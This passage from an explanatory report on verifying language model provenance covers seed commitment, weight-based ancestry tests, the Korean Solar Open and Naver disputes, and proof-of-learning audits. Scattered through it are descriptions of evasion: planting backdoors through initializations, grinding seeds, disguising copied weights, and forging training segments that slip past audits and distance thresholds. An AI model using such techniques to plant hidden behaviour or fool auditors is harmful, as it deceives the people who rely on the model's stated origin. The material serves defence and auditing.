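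No published experiment appears to show a pattern planted in an initialization surviving the full training of a language model. This is only mildly reassuring, since few people seem to have tried. It still makes sense for the groups to regenerate the initialization from a seed, which takes minutes and, if the generator is a standard one, removes the publisher's opportunity to plant such a pattern.

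Requiring a publisher to generate the initialization from a seed guards against planted backdoors because an attacker who plants one chooses the random numbers and the key together. In Collins and colleagues' main setting, an ordinary random row fits a given key about one time in five. The probability that all 1,200 rows fit by luck is roughly 1 in 10⁸⁴⁴, so no search through seeds would find one that works. In Bogdanov and colleagues' networks, even a clean table contains pairs of inputs with nearly equal outputs, but a publisher who has to start from a seed is no better at finding them than anyone else.

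### Searching for a convenient seed

A publisher who can't plant a pattern can still look for a seed with a less extreme property. Suppose that one seed in 100,000 has some property the publisher wants. After a million attempts, the probability of having found at least one such seed is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 99.995%

On average, the publisher would find ten such seeds. Everyone who regenerates the weights from the chosen seed will get a perfect match, because the publisher followed the program exactly and just did not disclose the other 999,999 attempts.

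A publisher could, for example, search for a seed that makes the untrained model favour a chosen token, one of the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) found in *Transformers Are Born Biased* that untrained models favour different tokens depending on the seed. If each of 50,000 tokens were equally likely to be the favourite, a publisher who tried 150,000 seeds would have about a 95% chance of finding one that favours the chosen token. Nobody has shown that this would affect the trained model's advice. Publishers also have innocent reasons to try several seeds, such as avoiding unstable training runs, so they should simply say how many they tried.

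A publisher who uses a familiar seed such as 42 can still choose among many initializations by varying something else, such as the order in which the program fills two tensors. Twenty such yes-or-no choices give more than a million different initializations, all with seed 42.

### Committing to the code before the seed exists

The publisher can rule out this kind of search by fixing every other choice first and then taking the seed from a source that nobody in the project controls. Two public sources are suitable. NIST, the US standards agency, publishes 512 random bits every minute. A network of independent organizations called drand publishes a new random value every few seconds. The groups could proceed as follows:

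1. They agree on the program, the library versions, the number format and the filling order.
2. They calculate the hash of the complete program, *c*, and record it with a signature in a public log.
3. In the same record, they name a future value from the public source, such as the first one after noon next Friday, and the rule for turning it into a seed.
4. When the value *r* appears, they calculate *seed* = *H*(*c*, *r*), where *H* is SHA-256. If the generator accepts only 64 bits, the rule must say which 64 to keep.
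5. They run the program once and publish the hashes of the tensors.
6. Members of the other groups check the date of the record, recalculate the seed and regenerate the weights.

The record has to come first, because a publisher who could change the program after seeing *r* would be able to search again. The record also has to cover failed attempts, since a publisher who dislikes the result could claim that the training run crashed and ask for another seed. The groups should therefore name the replacement value in advance and keep a public list of abandoned runs. With ten restarts, the chance of getting a property that one in 100,000 seeds would produce is still only about 1 in 10,000.

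Goldwasser and colleagues list three general remedies for untrusted random numbers: the client can supply them, the trainer can prove that it generated them properly, or several servers can generate them together. Using a public source of random numbers works much like having the client supply them. Proving that the numbers were generated properly currently requires considerably more computation than honest training.

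The third suits groups that don't want to rely on an outside source. Each group picks a secret number and publishes its hash. Once all the hashes are public, every group reveals its number, and they hash all the numbers together to get the seed. One honest group is enough to make the seed unpredictable beforehand. The last group to reveal its number can still calculate the seed first and refuse to reveal the number if it dislikes the result. If the others carry on without it, that group has had a choice between two seeds, and *k* groups acting together could have had up to 2ᵏ. The agreement should therefore require the groups to treat a refusal as a public failure and start again without the group that refused.

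### What an honest initialization leaves in the trained model

An honestly generated random initialization also affects a model's predictions. Li and colleagues fed random sequences of tokens to untrained models and recorded which token each model predicted next. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, a model that predicted all tokens equally often would predict each one for about 0.002% of sequences. A GPT-2-type model with 1.2 billion parameters, initialized with seed 43, predicted one token for 5.2% of 64-token sequences and 10.2% of 1,024-token sequences. With seed 42, the same model most often predicted a different token, for up to 6.35% of sequences.

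The effect that Li and colleagues call consistent across architectures varies widely in size. In a small GPT-2 model with 12 layers, the token that ranked first most often did so in 2.6% to 6.75% of cases. In a LLaMA-2 model of the same size, the range was only 0.06% to 0.09%, which is more than chance would explain but hardly an extreme preference.

They trace the bias to two parts of the model. The first applies a function that treats positive and negative numbers differently, which pushes the internal representations of all tokens in a common direction. After this step, two unrelated representations have a similarity of about 0.31, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the same direction. The second part, attention, combines information from the tokens in a sequence. Before training it works almost like a plain average, which keeps what the representations share and cancels much of the rest.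 In a simplified model with *T* tokens, the similarity becomes

*T* / (*T* + π − 1)

For 128 tokens, this gives 0.98, which matches the measured value. Almost any input then leads to nearly the same internal state, and the random weights determine which tokens that state makes more likely.

Training hides most of this bias but doesn't completely remove it. *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses what remains to test whether two models share an origin. It feeds the same random inputs to both models and selects outputs for which both have an unusually strong bias. For each of these outputs, it measures how similarly the two models rank the inputs, and it compares these correlations with those from pure noise. The result is a p-value, the probability of seeing correlations this strong between unrelated models. If it is below 0.01, the test classifies the models as related.

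Tong, Wang and colleagues trained small LLaMA-type models with 12 layers from four seeds, each on about 10 billion tokens of web text in the same order. Comparing each trained model with its own initialization gave p-values below 0.01 in every case. Comparisons with initializations from other seeds gave p-values from 0.035 to 0.956. The signal that survives training is tiny, with correlations of around 0.006 in one experiment. The conference version of *SeedPrints* (2026) describes the biases as "weak in magnitude".

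This test could help the groups check whether a developer trained from the initialization it published, which regeneration alone can't show. A volunteer could regenerate the initialization and test whether the finished model still carries traces of it. This would help in disputes over models advertised as trained from scratch.

The evidence is too limited to rely on the test alone. A threshold of 0.01 should give about one false match in 100 unrelated comparisons, so a volunteer who compares a model with hundreds of others should expect a few. The main experiment included four untrained pairs and four trained ones with different seeds, and the test correctly separated all eight. Even if the pairs were independent, eight correct results would be compatible with a false match rate as high as 31%.

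Tong and colleagues also tested larger models by comparing Llama 2, which has 7 billion parameters, with versions that other people had trained further on up to 500 billion tokens. Every p-value was below 0.01. On a benchmark of 58 models, the test ranked a related pair above an unrelated one about 99.2% of the time, roughly as well as two older methods. These comparisons start from trained weights, so they don't show whether traces of the original random numbers survive in a model of that size. Large models now train on trillions of tokens, hundreds of times more than the small models in the seed experiment.

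The traces are also too weak to suggest that an initialization could control what a trained model recommends. A reader is unlikely to notice the seed's effect on a model's answers. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* found that a classifier could tell apart texts by models that differed only in their seed, but the differences were subtle and lay mainly in how often the models used individual words. The differences shrank when the models trained long enough on the same data. An initialization's main practical effect may be on how models influence one another. Models with the same initialization can pass on traits through seemingly unrelated training data, which becomes a risk once contributors send in updates.

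## Testing whether one model was built from another

The civic group's volunteers say their model was built from an 8-billion-parameter model. If they are right, the two sets of weights should still resemble each other, but it is hard to know how much resemblance to expect between two models with no common ancestor.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests the null hypothesis, the assumption a statistical test tries to reject, that two models come from independent random initializations. Two models trained on the same data from different seeds count as independent, and so does a model trained from its own random weights to imitate another model's answers. A fine-tune and its parent share an initialization, so the hypothesis is false for them. SeedPrints looks for traces of a shared initialization in models' outputs, whereas most of the methods below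 compare weights directly.

### How shuffling a model gives an exact test

Each layer of a Llama-type model contains a small network that turns its input *x* into

*f*(*x*) = *D*(σ(*Gx*) ⊙ *Ux*)

*G*, *U* and *D* are tables of weights, σ is a fixed function that acts on each number separately, and ⊙ multiplies two lists position by position. Each position in those lists corresponds to one of the layer's hidden units. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has 11,008 hidden units per layer. Each unit has one row in *G*, one row in *U* and one column in *D*. Swapping units 5 and 9 in all three tables leaves the output exactly the same.

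The order of the units makes no difference to training either. The program draws every unit's starting weights from the same distribution, and the usual training methods adjust a unit without regard to its position. A shuffled initialization was therefore just as likely as the real one, and it would have led to the same trained model in shuffled order. To compare models A and B, Zhu and colleagues use this symmetry as follows:

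1. Calculate how similar A's weights are to B's, for example from the distance between them.
2. Make 99 copies of A, each with its hidden units in a new random order.
3. Calculate the similarity between each copy and B.
4. Rank the original A among all 100 versions. If it is the most similar to B, the p-value is 1/100.

If A and B are independent, A's real order has no connection with B's, so the original is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks and has exactly a 1% chance of coming first. The shuffled copies provide the comparison, so there is no need to estimate how similar unrelated models usually are. The p-value also stays correct if both models trained on the same text. If B is a fine-tune of A, unit 5 in A still resembles unit 5 in B, and shuffling destroys that resemblance.

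With 99 copies, the p-value can't fall below 0.01. A p-value of one in a million would require 999,999 copies, so Zhu and colleagues also use a shortcut. Their program pairs A's hidden units with B's in the way that makes the pairs as similar as possible overall, then measures how closely the pairing follows the original order (1 with 1, 2 with 2 and so on). A random pairing would match that order one time in six in a layer with three units, but would almost never come close to it in a layer with 11,008. The program calculates a p-value for each layer and combines them into one.

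Zhu and colleagues applied the tests to 21 public models with the 7-billion-parameter Llama architecture. These form 210 pairs, of which 69 are related, and the pairing tests gave extremely small p-values for all 69. They detected the link between Llama 2 and Llemma, a mathematics model, even though Llemma had trained on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5% as many as Llama 2 itself. The p-value for that pair was too small for the program's number format, which ends near 10⁻³⁰⁸. Comparisons of Llama 2 with four independent models gave p-values from 0.16 to 0.88. Testing also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

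The models' outputs were a much less reliable sign of whether one model was built from another. CodeLlama was built from Llama 2, but its next-token predictions differed more from Llama 2's than the predictions of two independent models did.

The p-value is exact only if A's training method treated all hidden units alike. A method that gave each position its own learning rate would break this condition. B can have any history, so a developer can test suspected copies of its own model without trusting the people who published them, and false alarms will be no more frequent than the p-value implies.

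A small p-value can mean that model A came from model B, that B came from A, or that both came from a third model. A dated signature in a public log can help distinguish these cases.

### Copies in disguise

The exact test can miss a copy if somebody reorders its hidden units after fine-tuning. Reordering doesn't change the copy's outputs, but unit 5 in the parent may now correspond to unit 8,210 in the copy. The parent's original order therefore no longer stands out among the shuffled ones.

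Zhu and colleagues' second test is designed to catch such copies, but it doesn't give an exact p-value. The program runs the same text through both models and records the values that *G* and *U* produce for every hidden unit. It then pairs the two models' units twice, once using the *G* values and once using the *U* values. In a reordered copy, both pairings recover the same shuffle, whereas in independent models the two pairings are unrelated. The shuffles match in a copy because the forger had to reorder *G* and *U* together to preserve the answers, though Zhu and colleagues only conjecture that a forger can't reorder one table without the other.

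No theorem establishes this test's false alarm rate. On the 141 independent pairs, its results spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as real p-values would, while every related pair scored practically zero. This supports using the test with a threshold such as 0.01, but not taking a result like 10⁻⁶⁰ literally, because 141 pairs are too few to show how often such extreme values occur by chance.

False alarms seem most likely between models with the same design and training data, so Zhu and colleagues trained two such models from different initializations. They ran the second test on four pairs of checkpoints and got p-values of 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and, after 18 billion tokens, 0.027. The lowest of four independent p-values would be 0.027 or less about one time in ten by chance, so this isn't alarming, but it is a reason to choose a strict threshold.

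To simulate a determined forger, they took Vicuna, a fine-tune of Llama 2, and replaced the small network in one layer with a new one twice as wide, trained from scratch to imitate the original. They repeated this for each of the 32 layers in turn, and the second test still linked the altered layer to Llama 2 every time. The test also works on parts of models with different architectures. For example, it identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had probably kept when it made the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

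Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, combine the weights so that some disguises cancel out. They multiply the table that leads into a layer's hidden units by the table that leads out of them, *M* = *W*_out *W*_in. If *P* is a reordering of the units, a disguised copy contains *PW*_in and *W*_out*P*ᵀ, and their product is

*W*_out*P*ᵀ*PW*_in = *W*_out*W*_in = *M*

Rescaling the units cancels in the same way.

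The product can't serve as a fingerprint yet, because training gives all such models large, mostly negative numbers on the diagonal of *M*. Thakur and Khoury subtract the average diagonal value and compare only what is left, which they call the centred residual signature. For example, suppose one model's *M* has the rows (−3, 1) and (2, −3), and another's has (−3, 2) and (−1, −3). Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists of numbers that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, is 18/23, or about 0.78. After subtracting the average diagonal value, −3, from each diagonal entry, the similarity is 0.

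When compared with Llama 2, the Llama 2 chat version scored 0.995, Vicuna 0.996 and the heavily retrained CodeLlama 0.336. Seven independent models with the same architecture all scored close to zero. Thakur and Khoury write that these seven stayed below 0.00005, but their table lists one at 0.0004. CodeLlama's score is still more than 800 times higher than that. When Thakur and Khoury shuffled the hidden units in fine-tunes from four public model families, the researchers' score changed by less than one ten-millionth, while a plain comparison of weights lost over 93% of its signal.

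Unlike Zhu and colleagues' second test, this method doesn't require running the models. However, both models must have the same number of layers and the same width, and the statistical guarantee is much weaker. Thakur and Khoury call two models related if their score exceeds the highest score among known independent models. With seven independent models for comparison, the method can't establish a p-value below 1/8, however high the two models score.

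Some disguises defeat some of these signals, and a forger with the resources to retrain much of a model may defeat more. Thakur and Khoury tried to suppress their own signal in a small network. Lowering a descendant's score to the threshold reduced the network's usefulness by about 1.5%, and pushing the score reliably below the threshold reduced it by 12%. They don't claim that other attacks would do as much damage to the network. A clear match is therefore stronger evidence of shared ancestry than a failed match is of independence.

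### Quicker comparisons

Quicker methods are usually enough to expose an honest mistake. The simplest is to treat each model's weights as one long list and calculate the cosine between the two lists. Fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, so the cosine usually stays high. *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports a similarity of 0.999 between Llama 2 and Vicuna with a method of this kind. The similarity to Llama 2 was only 0.51 for Llemma, and 0.39 for a reordered copy of Llama 2 that still computed the same answers.

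Another method compares how the spread of the weights changes from layer to layer. For one type of table, such as those used in attention, the program calculates the standard deviation of the weights in every layer of each model. Plotted in layer order, these values form a curve, and the program calculates the correlation between the two models' curves. The curve keeps its shape through a good deal of further training.

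A third option is to compare singular values, which describe how strongly a table of weights stretches its input in different directions. Reordering the table's rows or columns doesn't change them. Wang and colleagues calculate them for products of attention tables, so that rescaling cancels out too. Their score was 0.95 for Llemma and 0.98 for the reordered Llama 2. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) also uses singular values, to distinguish models of independent origin from those in the same series.

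The results depend on which tables the calculation uses. Thakur and Khoury compared small GPT-2 models using a plain distance between singular values, which ranked a related pair above an unrelated one only 73% of the time.

modelDNA, the free tool by Bin Adil and Aamir, combines these three comparisons with a fourth, of the short lists of weights in the normalization steps. It doesn't download the whole model. For each large table, it reads 32 blocks of 16,384 weights, about half a million in total. The table's role and layer determine where the blocks lie, so the tool samples the same positions in every model with tables of that shape. The cosine between two samples is then a good estimate of the cosine between the full tables. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this takes about two minutes and 100–300 MB of data on an ordinary computer.

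The tool is useful for quantized copies, which fail every hash comparison. The weights of a 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with those of the original model and 0.003 with those of an unrelated model of the same shape.

Bin Adil and Aamir tested modelDNA on 15 public models whose developers had documented the parent. They scored 13 of the models, and the tool picked the right parent out of eight candidates every time. The lowest probability it gave to a true parent was 0.94. In 107 comparisons with wrong parents, the highest was 0.66, below the 0.90 the tool requires to report a match. They expected the tool to abstain on the other two models. One developer had stretched a 32-layer parent to 48 layers, and modelDNA found no match because the layer counts differed. The other model was in a compressed format that the tool can't fully read.

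Thirteen correct answers out of 13 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 79%, and nobody had tried to disguise the tested models. Bin Adil and Aamir work independently of any institution, and their report hasn't been peer reviewed, but they have published their data and code so others can repeat the test. The civic group could reasonably use modelDNA to check a stated parent, but it shouldn't accuse anyone based on the tool's result alone. A "no match" result is even less conclusive, since the reference database holds only 37 base models.

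modelDNA can also estimate the recipe of a merge. The sampled weights of a merged model combine its parents' samples in the same proportions as the full weights, so the tool looks for the proportions that fit the samples best. The developer of Monarch-7B had published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 for its three parents, and modelDNA estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It nevertheless labelled the result ambiguous, because two of the parents were very similar. The user has to supply the candidate parents. In another case, when the true parent was missing from the list, the tool assigned a weight of 0.44 to a grandparent.

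### How similar unrelated models are

A similarity score means little until someone has measured how similar unrelated models are. In the 2025 dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE, the anonymous accusers reported a correlation of 0.927 between its spread curves and those of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, derived pairs exceed 0.9, but unrelated pairs typically have correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 rather than near zero. Unrelated models probably correlate this much because many trained models develop a similar pattern from the early layers to the late ones.

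The score is still above the background, which supports the accusation, but the gap is about 0.2 rather than 0.9. That gap also depends on which unrelated pairs are used to set the background. Models from two companies might correlate more if they use nearly the same design and similar data than if they share neither, so the most informative background would come from independent models that closely resemble Pangu and Qwen in design.

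Bin Adil and Aamir recount that people argued about the 0.927 figure on its own for days before anyone showed it next to the background. The repository with the analysis later disappeared, and no neutral party could rerun the numbers. Bin Adil and Aamir's account relies on the accusers' own analysis, so it doesn't confirm the accusation.

Wang and colleagues' singular-value score needs a background too. Against Llama 2, the unrelated Qwen2.5-7B scored 0, but OPT-6.7B, also unrelated, scored 0.50.

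### The accusation against Solar Open

A few months later, a high similarity score reported without a proper baseline started another dispute. South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT was running a competition to develop national AI models, which excluded fine-tuned versions of foreign models. Upstage, a start-up and one of five competing teams, presented its model Solar Open 100B on 30 December 2025. On 1 January 2026, Ko Seok-hyun, the head of the AI company Sionic AI, claimed that it derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, he had found 96.8% similarity in parts of the two models' LayerNorm weights. LayerNorm rescales the numbers inside a model to a common range, then multiplies each by a learned weight called a gain.

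Upstage replied the next day with a briefing for about 70 people from industry and government, which it also streamed on YouTube. The Korean news site Digital Today reports that Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, disclosed training logs and checkpoints. He also demanded an apology and answered the technical claims one by one.

Kim's main objection was that cosine similarity is the wrong measure for LayerNorm gains. They are similar in most models, he argued, so finding a match is like opening two English dictionaries and noticing that the contents are alike. Simple arithmetic supports him. Gains usually lie around a common positive value. Take two unrelated lists of four gains, both with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1:

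- *a* = (1.1, 0.9, 1.1, 0.9)
- *b* = (1.1, 1.1, 0.9, 0.9)

The sum of their products is 4.00 and each has a squared length of 4.04, so their cosine is 4.00/4.04, or 0.99. If we first subtract the mean, the lists become (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1), and the correlation is exactly 0. For long independent lists with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the cosine is about

μ² / (μ² + σ²)

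With μ = 1 and σ = 0.1, this gives 0.99 again, while the correlation after subtracting the means is typically within a few hundredths of zero for lists of 4,096 gains. Unrelated lists whose standard deviation is about 18% of their mean would have a cosine of 0.968, so Ko's figure is roughly what one might see with no copying. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations* reports that Upstage repeated the analysis with Pearson correlation, which subtracts the means, and said the patterns no longer matched.

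Kim also pointed out that the LayerNorm weights in question make up only 0.0004% of the model. The dimensions in Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) fit this figure. A model with 48 layers, two LayerNorms per layer and 4,096 gains in each has 393,216 gains, out of 102.6 billion weights. But this does not show, as he claimed, that the other 99.9996% is completely different. Comparing LayerNorms gives no information about the rest of the weights, and proper analysis of even a small part of a model can still find evidence of copying.

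Kim's figures on the tokenizer were less decisive. GLM's tokenizer has about 150,000 entries and Solar Open's has 196,000, with about 80,000 in common. Kim put the overlap at 41%, which is the share of Solar Open's vocabulary, against more than 70% for tokenizers of the same family. However, the same 80,000 entries make up 53% of GLM's smaller vocabulary. A developer could also give a copied model a new tokenizer, or train a model from scratch with an old one. The low overlap is therefore good evidence that Upstage made its own tokenizer, but only weak evidence about the origin of the weights.

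Ko deleted his report. In a later post he wrote that the two models' token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens, had almost the same distribution. He attributed this to nearly identical designs and training code, and claimed that Upstage had used most of GLM's training code without saying so. Kim answered that Zhipu AI hadn't published its training code, so Upstage couldn't have reused it. Kim acknowledged using parts of a Hugging Face codebase for running the model, under a licence that permits this, and said that Upstage had corrected the attribution.

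Upstage attributes the similarity to borrowing published designs, which doesn't transfer any weights. Solar Open is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many small networks. Upstage disclosed in its technical report that it compared its settings with those of GLM-4.5 and other models, and kept the arrangement of these networks close to that of GLM-4.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

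On 3 January Ko apologized to Kim and the industry. According to Asia Business Daily, he said he had gone public before further checks because the model was of national importance. A machine-learning researcher at Kakao had also concluded that Solar Open didn't derive from GLM-4.5-Air.

Refuting a bad argument for copying doesn't prove that nobody copied. The training logs are more important for establishing that, and the ministry had ten outside specialists review every team's logs and technical reports. Upstage passed this evaluation in January, and *Three-Way Race for the Top Spot* (Park, 2026) reports that it also passed the second in August.

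### Naver Cloud's borrowed encoder

Naver Cloud, another team in the competition, had openly reused weights. Its model HyperCLOVA X Seed 32B Think took its vision encoder, the module that converts images into numbers a language model can process, from Alibaba's Qwen family. On 15 January the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud for this reason, although Digital Today reports that the model had passed the performance tests.

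Naver argued that it had its own encoder and that the borrowed one played a minor part in the project. The licence allowed the reuse, and Naver's technical report had mentioned the encoders. According to Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026), Naver sent its explanation only after the evaluation had begun, and the ministry didn't consider it. The vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, agreed that there was no licensing problem, but objected that Naver had used the encoder's weights unchanged, while the project required teams to clear any existing weights and retrain with their own data. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* reports that Naver accepted the decision and chose not to reapply.

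Experts disagreed about whether the rule made sense. Kyung-jeon Lee, a professor at Kyung Hee University, told Digital Today that a country needs the right and the ability to modify and run a model independently, and that this doesn't require building the model from scratch. Seong-yeop Lee of Korea University thought the decision was predictable, because the models are meant for national infrastructure and shouldn't depend on foreign technology. He also suggested that the government define independence more concretely. The ministry promised more detailed guidelines.

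A useful statement of ancestry would therefore cover each part of a model separately. One overall score could easily miss a small borrowed module that a layer-by-layer comparison, such as Zhu and colleagues' second test, might find. How much the module matters depends on its use. The civic group could ignore a borrowed vision encoder if residents only type their complaints, but not if they can also upload photographs.

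### Models that learn from another model's answers

A developer could follow the Korean rule about weights and still copy much of the behaviour of a competitor's model through distillation, which means training a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. A student that starts from its own random initialization inherits none of the teacher's weights, so Zhu and colleagues' definition correctly classifies the two models as independent.

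Thakur and Khoury tested this with small GPT-2 models. Distilled students scored about 0.002 against their teachers and unrelated models averaged 0.003, so the method couldn't tell them apart, even though distillation had made the students' predictions agree measurably more often with their teachers'. Bin Adil and Aamir describe distillation as invisible to every method that compares weights. Detecting it requires comparing the models' answers, which can also be similar for other reasons, such as shared training data.

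Models trained from scratch often learn partly from text that other models wrote. Upstage generated 4.5 trillion tokens of synthetic training text for Solar Open, partly with machine-learning models, and trained on about 20 trillion tokens in total. This is consistent with its claim to have trained the weights from scratch, but users can't learn from that claim whose views the synthetic text contained.

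Suppose the association of car-park operators asks its slanted model 100,000 questions about town centres, and a start-up trains a new model on the answers, starting from its own random initialization. The new model would probably recommend more parking too, but every weight comparison described here would correctly show that its weights were not derived from those of the association's model. If the civic group used one model to cross-check the other, their agreement would look like confirmation, even though the new model had learned its slant from the association's.

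## Checking that the stated data and training produced the weights

Comparing weights can show that the civic group's model descends from the 8-billion-parameter model its volunteers name, but not whether they fine-tuned that model on council minutes alone or also on the landlords' leaflets. To find out, the group has to test the fourth claim, that this data and this recipe produced these weights.

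The standard way to check that ordinary software came from its published source code is to rebuild it under controlled conditions and compare the result with the official program bit by bit, which anyone can do. Zingg and colleagues describe two obstacles to doing the same with a language model. Retraining costs so much that very few organizations could repeat a large run. Repeating it would also almost certainly produce different weights, even with the same data and code, so a mismatch would not be evidence that the developer was dishonest.

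### Why the same recipe gives different weights

Computers store a model's numbers with a limited number of digits and round after nearly every operation, so the order of additions can change a sum. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, adds the other 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

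Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, give an example of adding 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 in two different orders. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding them in the order listed gives about 23.3828144, while adding 0.2 before the longer number gives 23.3828125. The two results differ by less than two millionths. A program that stores the sum in 16 bits must round it to either 23.375 or 23.390625, and the midpoint between them is exactly 23.3828125. The first sum rounds up and the second rounds down, which makes the difference about 8,000 times larger.

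Different types of graphics processor (GPU) split long sums among their thousands of small units differently, which can slightly change the results. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so these differences can grow. Srivastava and colleagues used the same software version, the same seed and settings that force repeatable operations, but training still gave different results on three types of NVIDIA GPU. They note that models trained on different GPUs can be equally accurate overall but disagree on many individual predictions.

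A group that can use the same type of hardware has an easier task. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, distinguish determinism, which means getting the same result every time on the same machine, from reproducibility, which means also getting it on different hardware. Most machine-learning software offers a deterministic mode. The civic group's fine-tuning is short, so a second volunteer could rent the same type of GPU, install the same software and repeat the training on the council minutes. If the new adapter has the same hash as the first one, the minutes and the recipe produced it. The hashes would differ if the first volunteer had mixed in the leaflets, but they would also differ if either volunteer had forgotten a setting.

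### Replaying parts of a run

For larger runs, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a way to check the training without repeating all of it. The developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals. As *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) sets out, the developer also records which data it used between checkpoints, a signature of that data, and settings such as the architecture and optimizer (the rule for adjusting the weights). The verifier then checks a segment of the run as follows:

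1. Load the checkpoint at the start of the segment.
2. Train from it with the recorded data and settings, for the recorded number of steps.
3. Measure the distance between the result and the developer's next checkpoint.
4. Accept the segment if the distance is below a threshold, δ.

The threshold allows for rounding differences between machines. It must be larger than the error of an honest replay but much smaller than the distance between two complete runs with different random choices.

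Jia and colleagues argued that forging such a record takes at least as much work as training the model. But a year later, all seven of them and Congyu Fang reported systemic weaknesses in the method in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022). *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed making the method scalable and making it resistant to attack as unsolved problems. In October 2026, Zingg and colleagues still considered the method too fragile to provide sufficient guarantees.

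### What a random audit catches

Even if every replay gave a certain answer, an audit of a few segments could easily miss a forgery. Suppose a developer divides a run into 1,000 segments and falsifies ten of them, and a verifier replays 100 segments at random. The probability that all ten false segments escape is

(900/1000) × (899/999) × … × (891/991) ≈ 0.35

The audit therefore has about a 65% chance of catching the developer, or 10% if only one segment is false. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of ten false segments, the verifier would need to replay about 260 segments. Catching a single false segment with the same probability would take 950, almost the entire run.

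An attacker may need to falsify only one segment, since a few poisoned documents can create a backdoor. The developer must also publish the hashes of all checkpoints before anyone chooses which segments to check, because a developer that knew the choice in advance could falsify only the other segments. The public random values that can supply a seed for an initialization could also be used to choose the segments.

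The verifier might replay suspicious segments rather than random ones. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) explains that proof-of-learning verifiers replay the segments in which the weights changed most, because they assume that honest training changes the weights only a little at a time. An attacker who knows this has a reason to spread a change over several segments.

The threshold leaves further room for forgery. Suppose that honest replays of an 8-billion-parameter model typically differ from the original by 0.000001 per weight. The ordinary (Euclidean) distance between the two sets of weights is then

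0.000001 × √8,000,000,000 ≈ 0.089

A forger who changes just 80 weights by 0.01 each produces the same distance, because 0.01 × √80 is also about 0.089. Any threshold that accepts the honest replay would also accept this forgery. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out more generally that a distance reduces a whole model to one number, so many different checkpoints can fall below the threshold. The forger can also make new changes of this size in every segment, since each replay starts from the developer's own checkpoint. Later training might undo some of these changes, but a verifier can't count on that.

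### Testing whether a model has just seen certain data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for signs of the training data in the checkpoints. A model tends to overfit temporarily, which means it predicts texts it has just trained on unusually well and then loses some of that advantage. If the civic group's volunteers say that a segment used the council minutes from 2019, a verifier can test whether the checkpoint at the end of that segment predicts those minutes better than one would otherwise expect. Choi and colleagues combined this test with having the developer commit to its random seed before training. In their experiments, the procedure caught every attack on proof-of-learning known at the time.

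Srivastava and colleagues object that the method works only for supervised learning and that models may not always overfit in this way. A more serious limit for the civic group is that the test checks only for data the developer has declared. If the volunteers had trained on all the minutes and also on a handful of undeclared leaflets, the test would still find traces of the minutes.

Zingg and colleagues suggest limiting the developer's choice of data instead. The developer would publish a hash of a large dataset, and a public source of random numbers would determine which of its texts the developer trains on and in what order. An attacker who can't choose the texts would have to plant more poisoned texts, which might make them easier to find. Outsiders would still need a way to confirm that the developer trained on the selected texts.

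### Making the replay exact

The threshold is unnecessary if an honest replay gives exactly the same weights. Srivastava and colleagues achieve this by recording how the developer's computer rounded. The developer calculates with more digits than the model needs, for example in 64 bits for a 32-bit model, and rounds the result after each operation, which usually removes the differences between GPUs. Differences remain when two GPUs get results on opposite sides of a halfway point, as in the example with 23.3828125. In those cases the developer records whether it rounded up or down, and the auditor rounds the same way.

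The auditor repeats the entire training run with this record and hashes its checkpoints. If its final result differs from the developer's, the two sides compare hashes at the midpoint of the run, then at the midpoint of the half where the disagreement began, and so on. With 1,000 checkpoints, they find the first difference in about ten comparisons. A judge with little computing power can then repeat only the training between the last matching checkpoint and the first differing one, and decide who was wrong. A developer that refuses to hand over a hash in time fails the audit.

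Srivastava and colleagues replicated training exactly on three types of GPU for two small models, an image classifier with 23 million parameters and a GPT-2 model with 117 million. According to Arun and colleagues, the record of rounding decisions for GPT-2 took 18 MB per training step, and training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long. They point out that the method fails if a difference between two GPUs ever grows beyond the extra digits.

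### Settling disagreements with a small referee

Arun and colleagues avoid the record of rounding decisions by making every computer add numbers in the same order. Their software library, RepOps, runs the parts of a calculation in parallel where the order doesn't matter and in a fixed sequence where it does. Their procedure, Verde, is for a client who pays two or more providers to run the same training:

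1. Each provider trains the model, saves checkpoints and sends the client a hash of the final result. If the hashes match, the client accepts the result.
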